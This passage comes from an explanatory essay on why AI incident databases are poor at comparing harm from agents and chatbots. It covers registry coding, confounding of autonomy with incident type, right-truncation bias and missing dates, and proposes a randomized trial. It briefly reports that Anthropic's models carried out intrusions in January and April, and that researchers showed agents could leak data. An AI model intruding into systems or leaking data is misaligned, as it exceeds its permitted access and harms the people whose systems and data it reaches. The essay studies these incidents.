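The figures of 380 and 36 are not a comparison of agents with chatbots, because the registry includes an event only if it involves something specific to agents, such as tool use or delegated authority. This excludes most ordinary chatbot errors. Damien Charlotin's database of court hallucinations alone has almost five times as many cases as the whole registry.

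The last column shows why harm rates taken from a catalogue can mislead. The much higher rate of harm in cases where a person acts on a system's output probably reflects how events get into the registry. The registry includes a security researcher's demonstration that an agent could leak data even if nobody lost anything, whereas a person's reliance on false output probably attracts attention only after it has gone wrong.

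Kumar and colleagues mark the causal role as debatable in 113 of the 487 records. Excluding the debatable records from the agent-acted group removes 65 records and changes its share of real harm only from 33% to 32%. Uncertain coding could affect the small group of 36 much more, because that group would nearly double if a different coder moved half of those 65 records into it.

### Why harm appears to rise with autonomy

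Kumar and colleagues looked at the registry's 336 records in which a generative AI system (one that produces text or other content) itself acted. Actual harm occurred in 8% of the records for assistants, 8% for systems that ask before acting, 24% for semi-autonomous systems and 54% for fully autonomous ones.

They warn against treating this as an effect of autonomy, because events involving different systems came to light in different ways. Some records describe real-world attacks or accidents, while others describe flaws that a researcher reported to the company responsible or demonstrated in an experiment. In the full registry, actual harm occurred in 179 of the 202 attacks and accidents but in only 5 of the 285 disclosures and demonstrations. The next table combines their figures into these two groups for each level of autonomy.

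| Autonomy | Records | Attacks and accidents, as a share of records | Real harm, as a share of records | Real harm among attacks and accidents | Real harm among disclosures and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 8% | 8% | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Asks before acting | 25 | 8% | 8% | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 31% | 24% | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 56% | 54% | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

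The share of incidents with real harm follows the share that are attacks or accidents almost exactly. Among attacks and accidents, harm is nearly always real, whatever the level of autonomy. Kumar and colleagues also recalculated each level's share of real harm for the full registry as if every level had the same mix of attacks, accidents, disclosures and demonstrations. The adjusted shares were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, with no steady rise, though they rest on very few attacks and accidents among systems that ask before acting.

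This does not show that autonomy is harmless. Fully autonomous systems may have more accidents because nobody approves what they do. If so, giving every level the same mix removes part of autonomy's effect. Kumar and colleagues therefore do not present the adjustment as a causal estimate. To find out whether autonomy causes harm, they would need to know how many systems were running at each level and how many of those did harm.

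The overall figures also depend heavily on who publishes. One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved real harm. Without that site, the share of records involving real harm rises from 24% to 31%, and without the ten largest sources it reaches 40%.

Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, so it stands to gain if agents look dangerous. Their conclusions run against that interest, since much of the paper explains why the registry cannot measure risk. The interest could still have influenced what they collected and how they labelled it. One person made or settled all the initial labels, and the second reviewer could see them, so there is no independent measure of how often two people would agree.

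### Why newer technology seems to have shorter delays

An incident enters a record only after somebody discovers it. If an agent made two errors last month, one that takes three days to find and one that takes two years, today's record contains only the first. This bias, called right truncation, removes long delays from any record and affects recent technology most. *Hospital length of stay for COVID-19 patients* describes the same bias in samples of completed hospital stays, which contain too many short stays because recent patients appear only if they left quickly.

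A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that people have used a technology for T months and that incidents occur evenly over that time. Suppose also that discovery delays follow an exponential distribution with mean m, which means that a hidden error is as likely to come to light in its tenth month as in its first. By the end of the period, people have discovered an incident that happened s months earlier with probability 1 − e^(−s/m). Averaging this over all values of s from 0 to T gives the share of incidents in the record:

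$$\text{share discovered} = 1 - \frac{m}{T}\left(1 - e^{-T/m}\right)$$

The average delay among those recorded incidents, with x standing for T/m, is

$$\text{mean recorded delay} = m\cdot\frac{x - 2 + (x+2)\,e^{-x}}{x - 1 + e^{-x}}$$

Now compare two technologies whose errors both take 12 months to discover on average.

| Time in use | Share of incidents discovered | Mean recorded delay | True mean delay |
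|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 37% | 3.4 months | 12 months |
| 36 months | 68% | 7.3 months | 12 months |

People find chatbot and agent errors equally quickly, but someone comparing the two incident records would conclude that they find agent errors more than twice as fast. Both records also understate how long errors take to find.

Growth in the number of incidents makes the bias worse because a larger share of them are recent. If their number has doubled every six months for a long time, the record contains only 42% of them, and those recorded have a mean delay of 5.0 months.

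Agents came into wide use later than chatbots, so right truncation (the absence of errors not yet found) makes their errors look quicker to find than they are. This could hide the difference people worry about, which is that agents' errors take longer to find. If incident records still showed clearly longer delays for agents, that would be stronger evidence than it first appears, because the bias works in the opposite direction.

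Wang and colleagues copied the two collections on 17 June 2026, before Anthropic discovered its models' intrusions of January and April, so their study could not have included those intrusions. Other undiscovered agent errors must be missing too, and they may explain part of the gap between 16% and 25% in the share of errors that nobody noticed in time.

Old totals change partly for the same reason. Our World in Data, which charts the AI Incident Database's annual counts, warns that the figures for past years may still be revised.

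Statistical corrections exist, but researchers often neglect them. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* found that studies of disease delays rarely handled right truncation and related biases correctly, and it offers a checklist in response. The simplest remedy is to give every incident the same time to come to light. In the example, an analyst could keep only incidents that happened at least six months before the end of the record, and only delays of up to six months. Both technologies would then show a mean delay of 2.8 months. However, this method discards the long delays that the comparison is meant to examine.

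### What the recorded dates measure

Even this remedy requires knowing when an error happened and when somebody discovered it, and the databases often lack both dates. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of what companies disclose about AI risks, draws on 9,001 incident records. Only 4,276 of them include a start date for the harm, and some of those dates are only a month or a year.

The AI Incident Database publishes a chart of "Reporting Lag", which its *Apps and Summaries* defines as the time between an incident and the first published report of it. This can be very different from discovery delay. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean lag of 170 days for 75 incidents involving self-driving cars. People in a crash know about it immediately, so most of that lag must have another cause, such as slow publication. For deepfakes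 (fabricated images or recordings of real people), the median lag since 2021 was one day. A mean and a median are not directly comparable, but a gap this wide suggests that the lag depends heavily on the type of incident.

Some harms have no single date to record. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use, or when the harm to the families ended. The database's editors also have to decide what counts as one incident. A chatbot that gives thousands of people the same false answer and an agent that deletes one person's photographs may each get a single entry.

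### No count of uses

Nobody knows how many times people have used chatbots or agents for comparable tasks, so incident counts can't be converted into rates. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count combines how readily people report incidents, how widely they use the technology, and how often that use causes harm.

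Self-driving cars in California are a rare case in which researchers can check a news-based incident record against a better one, because companies testing them there must report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 onwards. Companies reported at least one collision every month and as many as 22, while the database never had more than four incidents in a month and had none in 54% of months. The monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.12), and shifting one series by up to six months to allow for late reporting did not raise the correlation much. If news coverage tracks something as conspicuous as a car crash this badly, it is unlikely to track the wrong entries an AI agent makes in a database any better.

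The closest thing to a count of agent use covers one company's models. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as editing a file or sending a message. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The number of tool calls is not the number of uses, because one coding job may involve hundreds of calls and a restaurant booking only a few.

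Agents and chatbots have been doing different work. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent tool calls, while the best-dated chatbot errors come from court filings. Errors also come to light in different ways, since faulty code may stop a program from working, while the opposing side in a lawsuit reads the brief and can catch its mistakes. Comparing agent and chatbot incidents would therefore partly measure the difference between software and lawsuits.

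The most awkward gap in the databases is in the slow, diffuse and hard-to-attribute harms that people worry agents cause. Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters that an incident must pass before it reaches a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and report it, and the database's editors then have to find the report and judge that it qualifies. Slow, diffuse and hard-to-attribute harms are the least likely to pass these filters, so the databases are most likely to lack the incidents that would best support the worry about agents.

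The databases also miss harms that nobody traces to a chatbot, such as the waiters' lost tips. Daniel Atherton, who edits the AI Incident Database, told TIME that all the reporting in the world is "a fraction of the lived realities" of people harmed by AI. Nobody can say whether the databases miss more of the harm from agents or from chatbots.

### How to make a fair comparison

Wang and colleagues suggest a better approach, which is to keep the model and task the same, change only how much the system does before a person is involved, and ask whether the user could have seen, stopped or undone each failure. Adding dates would make this a test of whether people discover agents' errors later and find them harder to attribute.

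The housing office could run such a test. Suppose it has 2,000 grant records to update, each from an official notice. It assigns 1,000 at random to clerks, who ask a chatbot for the closing date, read the answer and enter it. An agent running on the same model updates the other 1,000 directly. Supervisors and applicants then use all the records as normal, without knowing who or what updated them. For each error, the office notes five dates:

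- when the system produced the wrong date;
- when the wrong date first harmed someone;
- when anyone first recognised the error;
- when investigators established where it came from;
- when the parties settled who was responsible.

After six months, auditors compare every record with its notice. The audit is the essential step because it finds errors nobody had discovered, which no incident database can do. It also gives both methods the same number of tasks and the same follow-up time.

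Suppose the model gets 50 dates wrong in each group. The clerks catch 20 of theirs before entering them, so 30 wrong dates reach the database from the clerks and 50 from the agent. Over the next six months, people discover 15 of the clerks' errors and 25 of the agent's, so agents would look worse than chatbots in an incident record. The audit would show that half of the wrong dates entered by each group stayed hidden. Errors that reached the database were therefore no harder to find when the agent had entered them, and the clerks helped by catching errors before entry.

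Whether the agent's errors were harder to discover depends on whether the 20 errors the clerks caught count as discovered. If they do, people found 35 of the chatbot's 50 errors and only 25 of the agent's. Researchers should publish the figures with and without the clerks' catches, because the difference between them measures the value of the human step.

A test of attribution should give investigators only the evidence that an office would normally have kept, and the office should vary that evidence on purpose. For example, the agent could do half its work under its own login and half under a clerk's, and half of the clerks could save their chatbot conversations. Otherwise a difference in record-keeping could be mistaken for a difference between agents and chatbots. Ezell and colleagues recommend that logs include timestamps, session identifiers and the exact version of the model.

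Evidence of an error's origin also depends on how long companies keep those logs. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some customers could arrange for it to store none. If nobody discovers an error until the third month, that evidence may be gone. Late discovery can lead to a dispute over where the error came from, and a comparison that recorded only the delay or only the dispute would miss the connection.

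A trial of this size could detect only large differences. With 30 errors in one group and 50 in the other, chance could move the gap between the two discovery rates by about 23 percentage points in either direction. Ten times as many records would reduce that to about 7. Even then, the trial would be unlikely to include a rare disaster such as a deleted database, and staff who knew about the trial might check more carefully than usual. The office would also have to protect real applicants, perhaps by honouring the true deadline whatever the form showed. This would prevent some of the complaints that normally lead people to discover such errors.

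Incident databases could not replace a trial, but better records would make them more useful. Wang and colleagues note that the two collections don't record the level of autonomy, the number of actions since a person was last involved, whether there was a checkpoint, whether anyone could undo the result, or who was harmed. The collections also lack separate dates for occurrence, discovery and attribution. Regulators may soon hold some of this information, since the European Union's AI Act requires companies to report certain serious incidents. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that the authorities receiving those reports have no duty to combine or publish them.
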